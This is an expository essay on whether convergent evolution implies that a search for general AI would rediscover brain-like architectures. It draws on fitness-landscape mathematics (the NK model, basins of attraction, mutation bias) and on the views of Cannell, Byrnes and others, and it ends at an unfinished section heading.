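# Does convergent evolution predict that a search for general intelligence would rediscover brain-like architectures?

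## The question and the argument behind it

Sharks and dolphins have nearly the same body shape, although sharks descend from early fish and dolphins from four-legged mammals. Ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, had this shape too. Biologists call it convergent evolution when lineages evolve similar traits independently rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor. The usual explanation is that all these animals had to swim fast without wasting energy, and few body shapes do this well under the laws of hydrodynamics, which are the same for all of them.

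Some researchers extend this reasoning from bodies to minds. Higher intelligence seems to have evolved several times, in apes, crows, whales and elephants among others, and an artificial intelligence has to solve many of the problems these animals solve. So perhaps any search for general intelligence (the ability to learn and solve a wide range of new problems, at about the human level or above) would produce something built like a brain. AI developers are running such a search now. Other researchers answer that many designs would work, and that the one a search finds depends on history.

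The answer affects how well anyone can forecast what advanced AI will be like. If the search leads to brain-like designs, neuroscience and psychology provide evidence about machines that do not exist yet. If it leads to other designs, those sciences describe one design among many, and people will have to study each AI system directly to learn how it behaves and fails.

### Convergence, inheritance and accident

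Sharks and dolphins both have a backbone because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Similarity inherited this way is called homology. It is much weaker evidence than independent evolution that a design is the best one available, because the trait evolved only once, however many species now have it. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, an essay for researchers who try to make AI systems act as people intend, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) write that a widespread trait cannot be very harmful, but only repeated, independent origins strongly suggest that it is uniquely useful.

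Kulveit and Hadshar hold that every case of convergence is contingent on something at a higher level, meaning that it depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Squid, octopuses and lobsters hunt in the same water as sharks, but none of them has a shark's shape, because that shape needs a spine. A follow-up essay, *Contingency*, gives the example of trees, which have evolved many times. All trees are vascular plants, which have special tissue for conducting water, and vascular plants evolved only once, some 420 to 430 million years ago. One should expect trees to evolve once vascular plants exist, but perhaps nothing like a tree would ever have grown without them.

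The precondition also depends on how "tree" is defined. If a tree must have a trunk that thickens in rings, tree ferns and coconut palms don't count, and the precondition narrows to being a seed plant. "Brain-like" is at least as loose a term as "tree", since two systems can be alike at one level of description but not at another.

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape, a map from each possible design to how well it does, with similar designs close together and better ones higher up. Mutation produces slightly different variants, the better ones leave more offspring, and over the generations the population moves uphill. It stops at a local optimum, a design that no single small change improves, though better designs may exist elsewhere. The basin of attraction of that optimum is the set of starting points from which the climb ends there. The ancestors of sharks,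 ichthyosaurs and dolphins were far apart on this map but in the same basin, while the ancestors of squid were outside it. The pull toward an optimum also affects only some traits. It shaped the bodies of sharks and dolphins but not their immune cells.

The early steps of a search can put a good design out of reach or make an unlikely one reachable, which is called path dependence. For example, feathers probably evolved for insulation and only later served for flight, as Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) recounts. A lineage that had no use for insulation might never have had feathers to fly with. A search can also have a bias, meaning that it proposes or reaches some designs more often than others regardless of how good they are. Suppose that mutation produces one kind of brain a thousand times as often as another. Evolution may then settle on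 the common kind repeatedly even if the rare kind is better, and the repetition would be better evidence about mutation than about intelligence.

### What a network's plan fixes and what training changes

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The network's architecture is its parts, how they are connected and its learning rules, all of which stay fixed while training changes the weights. In the simplest case, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The weights hold what the network has learned. When the network processes a picture or a sentence, the pattern of activity across its units is its representation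 of that input. Brains have a similar but less clean division between the wiring and learning rules that genes lay down and what an animal learns during its life.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks people often talk past each other because they confuse the two sides of this division. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he suspects that there may be only one practical kind of learning algorithm for general intelligence, but expects it to produce an immense variety of trained minds. A thousand brain-like learners with different reward functions (the rules that score outcomes as good or bad for the learner) could end up with wildly different desires. So even if AI does rediscover the brain's architecture, we can't infer from that alone what the AI will want.

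### The argument in premises

The inference from sharks to AI needs three premises.

1. Intelligent animals whose brains evolved separately have similar brain architectures.
2. The demands of the problem explain this similarity. Shared ancestry does not, and neither do limits peculiar to biology.
3. A search for general AI faces the same demands, with constraints and search biases similar enough to those of evolution.

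Conclusion: a search for general AI will find a brain-like architecture.

All three premises have to concern the same level of description. If separately evolved brains share a broad layout, but the demands on AI determine only some abstract principle of learning, the argument gives no reason to expect that layout in a machine. Doubts about the premises also add up, so someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together a chance of about 50%.

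Researchers use comparative anatomy to test whether separately evolved brains are alike. The most informative cases are intelligent animals whose last common ancestor had a very simple nervous system. Much of the work is determining which of their shared structures that ancestor already had.

Researchers need other kinds of evidence to explain the likeness. They can start many populations from the same point and see how often chance events change the outcome. They can work out mathematically how many solutions a task allows. They can also study artificial networks, which don't have to feed cells or fit inside a skull, so those limits cannot explain a resemblance between networks and brains. Daniel Yamins and colleagues at Stanford gave a deep learning system (a neural network with many layers) a task that brains solve, identifying objects in pictures, and only afterwards compared how the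 two did it. The methods were essentially the same, according to Stanford's *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain*. Daniel Bear, a member of the group, cautioned that the match was not pure coincidence, because the brain had directly inspired deep learning systems.

A much larger study, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, compared the internal representations of more than 600 language and vision models with human brain activity and interpreted the similarities as convergent evolution. It presents these similarities as arising despite fundamental differences in architecture, so the result gives little support to the idea that architectures converge. It may even count against that idea, if very different architectures can produce similar representations.

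Bear's caution applies to the whole history of AI. When engineers borrow an idea from neuroscience, the resulting likeness is the technological counterpart of homology, because the idea was discovered once and then copied. Byrnes therefore gives most weight to ideas that AI researchers came up with themselves and only later recognised in the brain. His examples, which he admits are controversial, include temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the change between one prediction of reward and the next, and self-supervised learning, in which it learns by predicting its own sensory input. Adjustable weights are weaker evidence, because AI researchers took them from neuroscience.

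Assessing the claim that AI developers face evolution's problem under similar conditions requires comparing what each search can try, what resources it uses, and which results it keeps. Someone can doubt this claim and still accept the argument's conclusion. Byrnes, for example, expects broadly brain-like approaches to succeed, but argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that natural selection is a poor model of how people will develop them.

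### Cannell: one practical design

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI, has defended the conclusion in its boldest form. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) argued that the genome supplies a general learning system, a reward system, a rough initial wiring plan and a small library of simple circuits, and that an animal learns nearly everything else. He was opposing the view, popularised by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that the mind is a collection of innate programs, each specialised for a problem our ancestors faced. His evidence included an experiment from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That tissue developed the features typical of visual cortex and came to work as visual cortex, though less well than normal.

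Cannell reasoned that if the brain is mostly a general learner, an engineer who wants general AI can either build such a learner or design every mental skill by hand, and that the learner is by far the more likely route. In exchanges with readers, he went further and said that practical general AI very different from the brain would be almost impossible to build. As further support, he argued that the brain already computes close to the physical limits of energy efficiency for its kind of hardware. Byrnes takes no firm view on whether that is true, but he does not see how it would help Cannell's case, since a very different algorithm might approach the same limits. This objection seems right.

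By 2023, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell was openly arguing from convergence. He wrote that intelligence rests on one simple method, roughly updating beliefs on evidence by the rules of probability, and that evolution found it several times and AI researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s. He also described another way for AI to become humanlike. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they partly copy the minds behind it. This resemblance is not evidence of convergence, because it comes from the data and would appear whatever the architecture.

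Cannell also argued that if learning makes the mind, upbringing decides what sort of mind a learner becomes, so people could raise an AI safely with the methods they use to raise children. He proposed educating AI systems in simulated worlds without computer technology and letting into the real world only designs that had behaved well there. His conclusion requires more than a shared architecture, because developers can give a brain-like learner any reward function, including one unlike that of any human or animal. The thousand learners that Byrnes imagines would not all grow up kind. Cannell acknowledged in 2023 that humanlike thinking does not by itself make an AI's goals safe.

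### Kulveit and Hadshar: convergence as a clue

Kulveit and Hadshar draw a weaker conclusion from convergence. They imagine alien scientists who know nothing of our physics and have only digital models of animals and some evolutionary history. The aliens could infer a fair amount about water from the similarities between sharks and dolphins. People who think about future AI are in a similar position, since nobody yet has a complete science of intelligence. Repeated outcomes in evolution may point to what Kulveit and Hadshar call deep selection pressures, which are strong and general enough to act on AI systems as well as on animals. For example, eyes and other visual organs arose possibly hundreds of times, and multicellular bodies at least 11 times. Evolution also produced ways of processing information, and these may carry over to machines better than the features of animal bodies do.

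Their test for whether a pattern will carry over is how far back one must go to find what it depends on. A pattern that needs only cells is more general than one that needs a spine, and a pattern that also appears in cultures and technologies is more general still. Intelligence does not yet clearly pass this test, because biologists disagree about what selected for it. One hypothesis is that competition among social animals did. A bigger brain soon stops bringing a net benefit if it only models a fixed environment, but when the important part of that environment is other intelligent animals, each gain in intelligence creates selection for further gains. If this is correct, the repeated evolution of intelligence in animals depended on social life, and one would have to ask whether AI training contains anything equivalent.

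A newer essay in the same line, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), warns that convergence can be real but fragile. In image recognition, for example, standard networks and people agree on what is an apple in ordinary photographs, but noise that a person can barely see can make a network classify the apple as a toaster. Networks that must give consistent answers across several image resolutions make mistakes that people can understand, such as taking a cloud for a mountain after someone has added a dark outline. Networks can learn the humanlike concept, but only with the right constraint in their design.

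### Many designs, and a history that picks one

Opponents of the inference argue from the number of possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of a space of possible minds to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). He wrote that all human minds fit into a tiny dot in this space, and that one AI might differ from another more than a person differs from a petunia. People and petunias share molecular machinery inherited from a common ancestor, but two AI designs may have no such common inheritance. Each additional bit of description doubles the number of possible designs, so a trillion bits allow about 2 to the power of a trillion designs, and any claim about all minds has that many chances to be false.

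The arithmetic shows that strange minds are possible, but not that a practical search would find one. Byrnes uses this distinction to reconcile the two camps, arguing that there can be a vast number of possible algorithms and still only one that is practical to run. The blogger segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects to such counting on the different grounds that most things that work resemble other things that work. For example, hands and feet have much the same bones, and the proteins with which we see red and green are about 96 per cent alike. But in these cases evolution reused its own parts. They show that a search that modifies what it already has stays near its starting point, which helps the opponents as much as it hurts them.

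The objection therefore succeeds only if many good local optima are within practical reach and the starting point determines which one a search finds. The essay *Contingency* imagines a world in which vascular plants never evolved and mosses grew tall by living on giant fungi. They would have met the same need for sunlight without anything a botanist would call a tree. Likewise, evolution arrived at brains after starting from animals with a few hundred neurons and very little energy to spare. Engineers start from digital chips and large stores of text, and the nearest optimum from there may be a different one.

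## What would make an AI architecture brain-like

Researchers call different things brain-like. *Rethinking Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for networks that grow their own structure and that people can easily interpret, although brains are hard to interpret. Some engineers use it for chips that send electrical pulses as nerve cells do, and a psychologist may mean a program that makes human mistakes. A search for general AI could produce one of these without the others, so it helps to separate them.

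### Five levels of likeness

| Level | What it covers | Test for likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical parts | Cells that fire electrical pulses (spikes), and the chemicals that carry signals between them | The components work by the same physical processes as neurons |
| Learning rules | How experience changes the connections | A connection changes in response to the same kinds of signal as a synapse, the junction between two neurons |
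| Large-scale plan | Which modules exist and how they connect | One can pair the modules of the two systems so that their jobs and connections correspond |
| Representations | The patterns of activity that encode inputs | Given the same inputs, the system differs from a brain no more than brains differ from one another |
| Behaviour | What the system does | Its answers, errors and uncertainty match those of people or animals |

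The first three levels make up a system's architecture. Representations and behaviour also depend on the training data, so a search could reproduce the brain's representations without finding its architecture.

The test for representations comes from *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025). Researchers present the same inputs, such as pictures, to several animals and a network, and record the activity in each. They measure the distance between each pair of animals' activity, and between the network's activity and each animal's. The network passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets of distances. Even two monkeys never match perfectly, so it would be unfair to require a network to resemble a monkey more closely than another monkey does. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a pass can also mean the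 recordings were too few or too simple to reveal a difference.

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) sets a similar standard for behaviour. A human-like system has to be unsure and make mistakes where people do, as well as getting the same answers right. By this standard, superhuman skill makes a system less brain-like. AI developers also have little reason to preserve human mistakes.

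### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing anything that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations the system uses, and the implementation level covers the physical things that carry out those steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting a list of names. One algorithm repeatedly swaps neighbouring names that are in the wrong order, and another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both solve the same problem, and a laptop or a person with index cards can carry out either one.

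Behaviour corresponds roughly to Marr's computational level and physical parts to his implementation level, but representations, learning rules and the large-scale plan all fall mostly within his algorithmic level. Two systems could match in one of these three respects and differ in the others, so Marr's scheme is too coarse to settle whether architectures converge.

Researchers also disagree about where implementation begins in an artificial network. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) count a language model's artificial units and circuits as its implementation. If the implementation is instead the machine that runs the program, as in the sorting example, the units belong to the algorithm.

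The lower levels determine the higher ones, but not the reverse. A machine's complete physical details determine which algorithm it runs, and the algorithm determines which problem it solves. But knowing that a machine sorts names, for example, is not enough to work out how it sorts them.

### Byrnes: a part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes defines brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) by its big-picture similarity to the key ingredients of human intelligence. His definition applies whether engineers copy these ingredients from neuroscience or reinvent them without looking at a brain, but only reinvention would be evidence of convergence.

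The ingredients Byrnes has in mind are principles of learning and thinking, which he accepts could run on a silicon chip. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he writes that the human brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. A model-based system also learns to predict the results of its actions, which allows it to plan.

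Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts learn from scratch, a phrase he explains in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026). A part learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life, like a neural network whose weights start at random. He thinks more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and he calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. Genes still supply their wiring plan, learning rules and settings such as how fast each region learns.

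*Two subsystems* (2026), the next post in the series, calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It contains innate reactions, such as a brainstem circuit in mice that detects an approaching bird and makes them run. Byrnes argues that the genome could not attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during life and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. Each subsystem therefore needs its own visual processing, and he would build an AI the same way.

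The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem. In a simplified example, Byrnes imagines that a human brainstem sends a reward for gaining status and a squirrel brainstem sends one for burying nuts, so the two similar cortices learn different things. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for any general intelligence, at least early in training. Byrnes expects programmers, by default, to replace the rest with drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance.

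Researchers disagree about how much of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among the likely supporters of his view, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and other believers in innate mental modules among its opponents. Another group thinks evolution has in effect pretrained the cortex, so that it can do useful things from the start. If either group of opponents is right, Byrnes's definition is incomplete, and an AI that starts from random weights is less brain-like than he supposes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses his division of the brain into learning and steering parts. Its author had earlier proposed that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. If so, a single reward would imitate the steering part poorly.

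### Do the missing details matter?

Many neuroscientists object that artificial neurons barely resemble real ones. Artificial neurons are based on a 1943 mathematical model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which described the neuron as a switch that is either on or off. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls that model "complete rubbish". Even a maggot neuron that only signals how far the body has stretched has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it signals the amount of stretch by firing faster or slower. An artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Brains also contain neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through whole regions and change how they work over seconds to minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine says one would have no idea where to put these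 in an artificial network.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026) reply in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that many such details help the brain run an algorithm without determining which one. Computer chips need precise impurities in their silicon to work, but these don't limit which programs the chips can run, whereas a computer's finite memory does. They suggest that the varied ion channels that let a neuron work at different temperatures are like the impurities. Details that do limit the algorithm include the energy neurons use when active and the fact that they cannot fire at a negative rate. When researchers add these two constraints to simple artificial networks, the networks often develop units that respond like particular neurons in the brain.

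Whittington and Dorrell suspect that spikes, dendrites (the branches through which neurons receive signals) and ion channels matter little to the brain's algorithm in most known cases. They admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where nobody knows the algorithm. O'Reilly similarly says in Discover Magazine's *AI and the Human Brain* that artificial units do something like what real neurons do.

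The reply works less well for learning rules. Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. A synapse in the brain seems to have access only to nearby signals. Whittington and Dorrell themselves count this as a detail that limits the algorithm, because it makes exact backpropagation in the brain implausible. The brain might still approximate backpropagation, and in 2017 Whittington and Rafal Bogacz described a network that does so using only local changes. Whether an artificial network's learning rule is brain-like therefore depends partly on how close an approximation has to be to count.

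### Four hard cases

A convolutional network recognises objects in pictures by finding small patterns first. It passes filters over the picture, and each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs. A pooling step merges neighbouring responses so that exact position matters less. The next layer applies filters to the results, and after many layers some units respond to ears or faces. Engineers took the scheme from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex, so its large-scale plan is brain-like, but it covers only one pathway. The network has nothing like a hippocampus or a brainstem, and the standard version lacks the visual system's feedback connections.

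The network's physical parts are not brain-like, and whether its learning rule, backpropagation, is brain-like is disputed. Its representations are more brain-like, since similar networks predict activity in one visual area of macaques about 90 per cent as well as other macaques' brains do. Its behaviour resembles ours on ordinary photographs but not always on slightly altered ones, as in the example of the apple and the toaster.

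Most language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step compares each token's list with those of the earlier tokens and mixes in information from the most relevant ones, so the list for "it" can take up information about the noun "it" stands for. A small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the transformer gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

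A transformer has no separate steering part, and information moves through its layers in one direction, although each new token becomes input for the next pass. It repeats the same kind of layer many times, but this is weak evidence that it resembles the brain, even if Byrnes is right that every area of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, because repetition is an easy way to build anything large.

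The transformer learns by predicting its own input, as the cortex may do, but Byrnes considers its use of these predictions unlike anything in biology. The model outputs the word it predicts, whereas a person can predict what a speaker will say next without saying it. Developers now also train language models with rewards, which reduces this difference. Researchers still disagree about how closely the transformer's representations match the brain's, and as of 2025 no model had met Feather and colleagues' standard for language.

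Language models behave like people in some ways but not in others. Ku and colleagues report that models, like people, more readily accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable. But people who can count 30 letters can count 29 about as reliably, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, could not. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 and only 17 per cent of the time when there were 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text.

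Developers often connect a language model to a search engine, a place to run code and files for storing notes. These tools need not change the network or its learning rule, so they mainly affect how brain-like the system is in its large-scale plan and behaviour. A store of notes is a little like the hippocampus, which the brain uses to record events, and adding a memory can make a network more brain-like. Whittington and Dorrell describe recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, that learned to remember sequences. Networks without an external memory developed activity like that of the prefrontal cortex, while those with one developed activity like that of the hippocampal formation.

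But those networks learned their task with the memory attached. A language model usually reads its notes back as text, which makes it more like a person with a notebook. Most people would not call the notebook part of the brain's architecture, although the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that it can be part of the mind. Saving a note also doesn't change the model's weights, whereas the brain-like AGI that Byrnes describes would keep learning and changing as it ran.

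A full simulation of a brain would calculate the activity of every neuron and the changes in every synapse. If accurate, it would be brain-like in its learning rules, large-scale plan, representations and behaviour. Whether its physical parts would be brain-like is disputed, because it would reproduce spikes and chemical signals as numbers in a computer. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that a digital computer works in separate steps, which an operator can slow down or pause. Those who define physical parts by the cells' pattern of cause and effect may accept the simulated neurons, while those who care about the physical process itself will reject them.

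A simulated brain would also lack a body. Chandaria and colleagues split Marr's implementation level into the causal structure of the hardware, the functions of a living body, and interaction with an environment. Byrnes thinks engineers could supply whatever intelligence needs from the last two, for example with simulated hormones or a virtual body.

### Two errors to avoid

People often infer that two systems are alike at one level because they are alike at another. Psychologists, for example, have used patterns in human behaviour to argue that the mind works by manipulating symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks now behave in similar ways, so we cannot infer from the behaviour which algorithm people use. Similar representations do not imply a similar architecture either. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that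 models with drastically different designs and training match brain recordings about equally well.

A network with brain-like parts doesn't necessarily have brain-like larger patterns either. Spiking networks, whose units fire pulses as neurons do, often predict brain activity worse than ordinary artificial networks, according to Feather and colleagues. This is consistent with Marr's scheme, in which only the complete physical details determine everything else. Two machines can share one kind of component and run entirely different algorithms, just as two computers with the same chip can run different programs.

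The other error is to describe a level so loosely that any capable system passes. Brains and artificial networks both process information through connected units and change the connections as they learn, but so does almost any network that learns. Byrnes's division would be just as loose if it meant only that one part learns and another supplies rewards. Every reinforcement learning program would then qualify, because its programmer has to write a reward function. His full account also requires planning with a learned model of the world, continued learning, and innate reactions with their own sensory processing. A language model trained only to predict text would not meet these requirements, however capable it was.

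## Why a biased search among many local optima might converge

People who disagree about whether AI will resemble the brain often assume that the number of workable designs settles the question. Yudkowsky and others cite the vast number of possible minds as a reason not to expect AI to be like us. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, an informal blog post, argues instead that if a huge variety of intelligences were possible, evolution would be unlikely to reach similar ones in primates, birds and octopuses, so perhaps only one kind is possible.

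Both inferences assume that a search is about equally likely to end at any workable design. If it strongly favours some designs, separate searches can often end at the same one even though many others would work. We can calculate how often this would happen with a simple model from theoretical biology.

### Peaks in the NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model to produce fitness landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. A design has N parts, each with two possible settings. Each part's contribution to the design's fitness depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts. The modeller draws these contributions at random. A search then changes one part at a time and keeps each change that raises fitness.

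When K is 0, each part has one best setting, regardless of how the other parts are set. The search can find these settings in any order and always ends at the same peak. Interactions between parts can create more peaks. For example, a metric bolt fits a metric nut and an imperial bolt fits an imperial nut. Starting from the metric pair, swapping only the bolt or only the nut gives a pair that doesn't fit, so the metric pair is a local optimum even if the imperial pair would be stronger.

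The most rugged case is K = N − 1, in which every part affects every other. A single change then alters every part's contribution, so a design's fitness gives no hint of its neighbours' fitness. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, derive the expected number of peaks in a random landscape of this kind. A design has N neighbours, one for each part that could change. It is a local optimum if its fitness is the highest of these N + 1 random values, and since each value is equally likely to be the highest, the chance of this is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of local optima is

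2^N / (N + 1)

With 10 parts there are 1,024 designs and, on average, about 93 local optima. The standard deviation is about 6, so most landscapes of this size have between 80 and 105.

The same formula resolves a dispute from the 1930s. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes, feared that innumerable low peaks would trap evolving populations. Ronald Fisher thought that peaks must be rare in organisms with many genes, because a peak has to be better than all its neighbours. Both were right about random landscapes. With 100 parts, only one design in 101 is a peak, but there are so many designs that more than 10^28 of them are peaks.

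Weaker interactions produce fewer peaks. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) covers the case where parts interact only within separate groups. Such a design is at a peak only if every group is at its own peak, so the expected number of peaks is the product of the expected numbers for the groups. Ten parts in five pairs have about 4 peaks on average, and ten parts in two groups of five have about 28. Real landscapes usually fall between the smooth and the fully random cases. The random case, with its 93 peaks, is therefore a hard test for the convergence argument, because nothing in the model makes one peak resemble another.

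### The chance that two searches agree

Suppose that two searches start independently on the same landscape. Let p₁ be the chance that a search ends at the first optimum, p₂ the chance that it ends at the second, and so on. Both searches end at the first optimum with a chance of p₁ × p₁. Adding up the optima gives the chance that the two searches end at the same one:

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

*Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) used this sum to measure how often two populations would evolve through the same series of mutations. *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) also credits a 2005 paper by Orr with the measure.

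If a search always takes the steepest step uphill, each starting point leads to one optimum, and p is the share of starting points in that optimum's basin. If the search takes the first improvement it finds, the same starting point can lead to several optima, so their basins overlap. Then p is the overall chance of ending at the optimum, and the sum works the same way.

With 93 equal basins, each p is 1/93, and the chance that the two searches reach the same optimum is also 1/93, or about 1 per cent. If one basin instead holds half of the starting points and the other 92 share the rest equally, the chance rises to about 25.3 per cent, of which the large basin contributes 25 (0.5 × 0.5). There are still 93 local optima, and the one in the large basin need not be the best.

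*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* notes that, in general, the chance of agreement falls with the number of options and rises with the variance in their probabilities. With n options, it equals 1/n plus n times the variance.

Ordinary ruggedness does not make basins unequal enough to matter much. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues, 2008) mapped every basin in NK landscapes with 16 and 18 parts by following the steepest climb from each possible design. In the more rugged landscapes, basin sizes were close to an exponential distribution, with many small basins and a few large ones. The standard deviation of such a distribution equals its mean, which makes two searches twice as likely to reach the same optimum as they would be if all basins were the same size. With 93 optima, the chance rises from about 1 per cent to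 about 2.

Higher peaks also tended to have wider basins, so the best design was easier to find than any other single design. But its basin shrank quickly as K increased, and in the most rugged landscapes it was one of thousands of peaks. Separate searches would often agree on landscapes like these only if they had a stronger bias from some other source.

Roy's example shows that counting the available paths can greatly underestimate how often two populations will follow the same one. Five mutations in a bacterial enzyme together give strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. They can occur in 120 orders, but earlier laboratory work had found only 18 in which every step increases resistance. If those 18 were equally likely, two populations would follow the same one 5.6 per cent of the time. Roy calculated that the figure would be 7.8 per cent if all improvements were equally likely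 to spread, and 20.9 per cent if larger improvements were more likely to spread.

Roy then let mutations reverse and let two occur at once, which raised the number of usable routes from 18 to 4,800. If all the routes were equally likely, two populations would almost never take the same one. But when double mutations were 1 per cent as likely as single ones, the chance of both taking the same route was still 5.8 per cent under the first assumption and 15 per cent under the second. These figures concern the route evolution takes, since every route leads to the same resistant enzyme, but the same arithmetic applies to destinations.

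### Agreement on a feature

People who claim that two brains have converged usually mean that the brains share a feature, such as a layered structure or a separate module for memory, and seldom that they are identical. Many different designs could have such a feature. Suppose that 80 of the 93 optima have a particular feature and that a search is equally likely to end at any of the 93. Two independent searches would then both end at designs with the feature about 74 per cent of the time (80/93 squared), but at the same optimum only about 1 per cent of the time.

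The difference increases with more searches. Four independent searches would all show the shared feature about 55 per cent of the time. If instead half of the starting points led to a single optimum, all four searches would end there only about 6 per cent of the time.

Convergence requires only that some optima have much larger basins of attraction than others, or that most of the optima a search is likely to reach have something in common, so it can happen without a single best design. Similar minds could therefore evolve repeatedly even if a great many kinds were possible, which weakens the case for a single kind of intelligence. It also weakens the argument that, because many designs would work, AI must be different from brains.

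In many practical problems, local optima lie closer to one another and to the best solution than randomly chosen designs do, according to *Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014). One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have found the same clustering in NK landscapes, although it cannot occur in the fully random case. In the travelling salesman problem, however, the cluster splits into several groups near the best route, and a search can get stuck in the wrong one.

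However, a few shared features are weak evidence of convergence. If half of all workable designs have a feature, and a search is equally likely to reach any design, two unrelated searches will match on that feature half the time, counting cases where both designs lack it. A biologist who compares two brains on 20 such features should expect about 10 matches by chance. If the biologist reports only the matches, a chance result will look like convergence.

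### Forms that mutation produces often

Selection can act only on the variants that arise, and some arise far more often than others. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, studied this with RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds into a shape. Many sequences can fold into the same shape, and a small fraction of the shapes accounts for most of the sequences. A random mutation is therefore much more likely to produce a common shape than a rare one.

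In Schaper and Louis's simulations, a population began with one shape and drifted among the sequences that produce it. The time before another shape first appeared was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutations from the original shape produced the new one. These waiting times differed by a factor of about ten billion across the shapes within reach. They then made two new shapes fitter than the original, one common and one rare, with no single mutation leading from one to the other. The common shape usually took over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter.

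A form with a large advantage may still lose to a worse one that mutation produces more often, as a rough calculation shows. Most new beneficial mutations die out by chance while they are still rare, and the chance that one spreads is about twice its advantage. Suppose a common form gives an advantage of 1 per cent and a rare form 10 per cent, but mutation produces the common form a thousand times as often. The rare form is ten times as likely to spread each time it appears, but the common form is still about a hundred times as likely to take over first. Two separate populations would then end up with the same form about 98 per cent of the time, and it would nearly always be the worse one.

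This effect depends on variants arriving one at a time. If two variants are present together, they compete and the fitter one tends to win. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes simulations by Cano and colleagues that varied the supply of mutations (population size times mutation rate). At a supply of about 0.0001, the bias in mutation carried over fully into the changes that spread. Most of its influence disappeared as the supply rose from 0.01 to 1. A search that compares many candidates at once should therefore be less subject to this kind of bias.

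Evidence suggests that the bias matters in nature too. For RNA chains of 20 letters, about ten billion times as many sequences fold into the most common shape as into the rarest, and for chains of 100 letters the estimated ratio is over 10^50. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that random sampling of sequences, without selection, predicts remarkably well how often different shapes occur in nature. Selection may still have played a role by preserving shapes that worked well enough among those that mutation supplied.

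Researchers can make this comparison for RNA because computer programs can predict a molecule's shape from its sequence. No program can predict a brain's structure from a genome, so nobody can yet calculate which brain plans mutation produces most often.

### A preference for simplicity

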